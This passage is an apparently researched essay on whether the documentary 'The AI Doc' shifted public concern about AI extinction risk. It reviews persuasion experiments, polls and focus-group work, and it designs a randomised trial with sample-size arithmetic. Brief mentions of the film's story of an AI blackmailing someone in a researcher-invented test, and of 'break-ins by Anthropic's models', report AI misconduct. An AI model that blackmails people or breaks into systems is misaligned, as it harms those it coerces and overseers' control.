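Grace's dummy argument claimed that AI would contribute a lot to making music, which is no reason to fear extinction. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. The exact rankings are unreliable because each argument had about 45 readers, but the difference is a good reason not to measure persuasion by asking people whether an argument is persuasive.

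The argument from expert opinion did worst. It apparently led readers to think that experts put the risk at around 5%, which gave anyone who had started with a higher estimate a reason to lower it. Citing the median from the 2023 survey of researchers would have made *The AI Doc* more accurate, but might also have made it less alarming.

A small early round of Grace's polls is even more relevant to Roher's film, because she printed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. When she removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. Roher follows his warnings with a long section of optimists, so his film could conceivably leave some viewers less worried than they were at the start. At the Harvard evening, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, but Soares had the chance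 to answer them, whereas the experts in the film never meet.

Wilson used a quicker method in a pilot study of a three-minute article on superintelligence, asking readers afterwards how their views had changed. 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe from AI, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Howell found that people are bad at reporting changes in their own views, and asking them directly encourages them to say that the article worked.

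### Extinction against jobs and children

Extinction looks like a poor choice of theme for campaigns warning about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

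Trippenbach and two of his three co-authors work for groups that want to mobilise the public or advise governments on AI, and they had no obvious reason to want this result. Their explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't connect with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

However, the exercise measures only which messages people prefer, so a message that ranked last could still persuade people. It also has the weakness that Grace's dummy argument exposed, because people were again judging what was compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the ranking as a guide to what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the survey had to do either. In their own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought retraining was their own responsibility.

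The ranking also can't account for overlap between themes. Harris's remark about children who won't reach high school, for example, is a message about both extinction and children.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested Bender's objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

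The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small but fairly solid. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, and every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

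This is the best evidence available on the distraction argument, and it counts against one version of it, since hearing about extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. It also gives little support to Merchant's hope that fear of extinction will lead people to care more about present harms, because the only clear increase of that kind, in the first experiment, was smaller in the third. Surveys of readers can't test much of the critics' complaint, which is that film time and legislators' time given to people like Yudkowsky are not available to people like Gebru, whatever the effect on audiences.

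Longer texts may change opinions more than headlines do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, the readers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was 147,324, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. This figure measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not the size of the shift.

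The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but they were asked different questions about testing before and after, and the wording of the second set may have led to gloomier answers. The result was inconclusive on the question closest to existential risk, whether people might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues tested only the change among the Doomsday readers, without subtracting the change among people who had read neutral articles, so the result has the same limitation as the Harvard survey.

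Their main experiment compared groups to test whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make software sound like a person. Among 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference. One reviewer retold the film's blackmail story as an AI that "decided" to blackmail someone, and that verb may do less harm than critics of such language fear. Leaving out the fact that researchers had invented the company changes the substance of the story, which is what seemed to influence Hou's readers.

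### Changing minds and getting signatures

Nearly all these studies report only what people think. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support and sign a petition, but their article gives only the results for beliefs. A campaign needs people to act, and the largest recent experiments on action suggest that opinions predict it poorly.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots talk to British adults for about seven minutes and try to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first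 experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used different strategies.

The researchers then compared versions of the chatbot and found that those that most changed people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, though with so few versions the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the results for individual versions fit this pattern. A chatbot that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a chatbot free to combine every strategy.

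Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If that holds for films, the self-selected audience that makes *The AI Doc* hard to study is a good audience for its campaign. Viewers who arrive worried won't become much more worried, so they shouldn't be counted as converts, but they may be the ones who write to a senator if given a simple way to do it.

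Unlike a film, the chatbot could answer each person's objections. The participants were also paid to pay attention, and the petition was one click away when the conversation ended. *The AI Doc* shows a QR code after 104 minutes, when people are getting ready to leave.

### Whether a national poll could detect the film

No known poll asked Americans the same questions before and after the film opened in March 2026, so campaigners lack the polling evidence to credit it with any rise in national concern since then. Some polls that look recent were conducted before the film opened. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published a national survey of 2,519 adults, which found that people saw both risks and benefits in AI and that the subject had not become polarised by party. Its fieldwork took place in October 2025, so it can serve only as a baseline. A series by Rethink Priorities, a research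 organisation, would better suit a before-and-after comparison, with one wave in the summer of 2024 and another of about 5,600 adults in early 2025.

On some questions, support was already so high that persuasion could add little. A Gallup poll of October 2025, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development.

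A bigger problem is that too few people watched the film for a poll to detect its effect on them. The charts imply at most 4.7 million Netflix views in the first 13 days. If each view was by a different American adult watching alone, and the film turned 6% of them from unworried to worried, that would be 282,000 people, or about 0.1% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Two polls the size of Wisconsin's would have a good chance of detecting a change only if it were about 4 points, 40 times as large. Any national shift large enough to detect must therefore have come mainly from something that reached far more people. The film could have contributed through newspaper coverage and conversation, but a poll can't separate that from everything else people read and talked about.

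By the time the film reached Netflix in September 2026, people had other new reasons to worry: the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the AI employees' open letter and Coxon's resignation.

Campaigners also paid for online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored a SciShow episode on YouTube that had 1.8 million views, about 17 times the number of cinema tickets the film sold.

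Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how the Hugging Face attack affected views of AI risk. In focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the attack. Participants stopped treating catastrophe as far-fetched, and many were horrified.

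This is a problem for *The AI Doc*, which relies heavily on the word of executives and experts and was finished before the attack. It also undermines any claim that the film caused a rise in worry after July, because the attack is a rival cause and visibly affected people in a room. But Engagious gives no figures. It had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the attack may not explain the whole effect.

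Most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session, so the attack may have moved national polls in August less than people who follow AI would assume. Its effect probably grew later, once midterm candidates began to talk about AI.

The participants supported all six policies in the script, such as a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that is generally true, a campaign for those policies doesn't first need to convince people that humanity might die out. The optimists' case did badly. Participants doubted the promises about health and food, and they didn't believe that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a promise close to what some of Roher's guests say. However, the firm was looking for messages that build support for safety rules, and real optimists might have written a better script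 for their side.

The best time to detect an effect of the cinema release was between April and early July, after the film opened and before the attack on Hugging Face. A rise between October 2025 and June 2026 would at least have had fewer rival explanations than a later one. Once the film was on Netflix, only a randomised trial could have isolated its effect.

### A trial of *The AI Doc*

Such a trial would randomly divide people into four groups:

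| | With a call to action | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | Group A | Group B |
| A film of similar length on an unrelated subject | Group C | Group D |

The call to action should be one specific request, such as messaging a senator about a named bill. Each participant would get a personal link, so the researchers could count messages instead of asking people whether they had sent one. Groups B and D would see no request, so group B's copy of the film would have to stop before the closing appeal and QR code.

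Group C may look odd, because its members would watch a film about something else and then get a request about AI. It is there to show how many people would send a message simply because somebody asked them to. With invented figures, suppose that the share who contact a senator is 12% in group A, 4% in B, 7% in C and 3% in D. The film adds 1 point without a request (4 − 3) and 5 points with one (12 − 7). The extra 4 points are what the film and the request achieve together and neither achieves alone:

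**combined effect = (A − B) − (C − D) = (12 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 4 points**

A campaign with those results would know that the film is nearly useless for producing action unless a clear request follows it.

Before dividing participants into groups, the researchers should ask how much each person would like to watch each film. The answers would show whether a film affects people differently if they would have chosen to watch it, which none of the studies above can show.

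Afterwards, researchers should ask about existential and societal risk separately and test what people learned, for example by asking whether the company in the blackmail story was real. If more people in group A or B get this wrong than in the groups that saw another film, Roher's film has raised concern partly by leaving viewers less informed.

Three months later, everyone, including those who had received no request before, would answer the same questions again and get a new request. In Howell's study, viewers had lost their extra motivation by that time. If another incident like the one in July happened in the meantime and the film made people take it more seriously, that would rightly count as an effect of the film.

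The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual approximation is:

**n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the share who would say yes anyway, and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 is rounded from 15.7, which is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there, which gives the 1.96, and want an 80% chance of seeing one that is, which gives the 0.84.

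To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who are worried about AI:

**n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600**

Four groups of that size total 6,400 people. By the same formula, a trial with 89 people in each group, the number Kestin and Soares could match, would reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

Studying a rare action takes fewer people than one might expect if the film has a large relative effect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who contact a senator takes about 1,160 people per group, using 3% for *p*. The combined effect of film and request is harder to detect because it depends on four uncertain numbers instead of two. For a yes-or-no question near 50%, 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a combined effect of about 7 points, and detecting 5 points would take 3,200 per group.

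Some participants will also drop out before the follow-up. Howell kept 67% of her viewers until her first follow-up. At that rate, the trial would have to start with about 2,380 people in each group, or 9,520 in all, to finish with 1,600 in each. The researchers would have to check that the groups lost similar numbers and similar kinds of people. They would also have to analyze everyone in their original group, including people who switched the film off after ten minutes, because otherwise they would be comparing the film's most patient viewers with everyone in the other groups.

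Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, paying 9,520 people for two hours each would cost about $314,000, not counting the follow-up payments, the survey company's fee and permission to use the film. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign in March 2026 cost $8 million, about 25 times as much.
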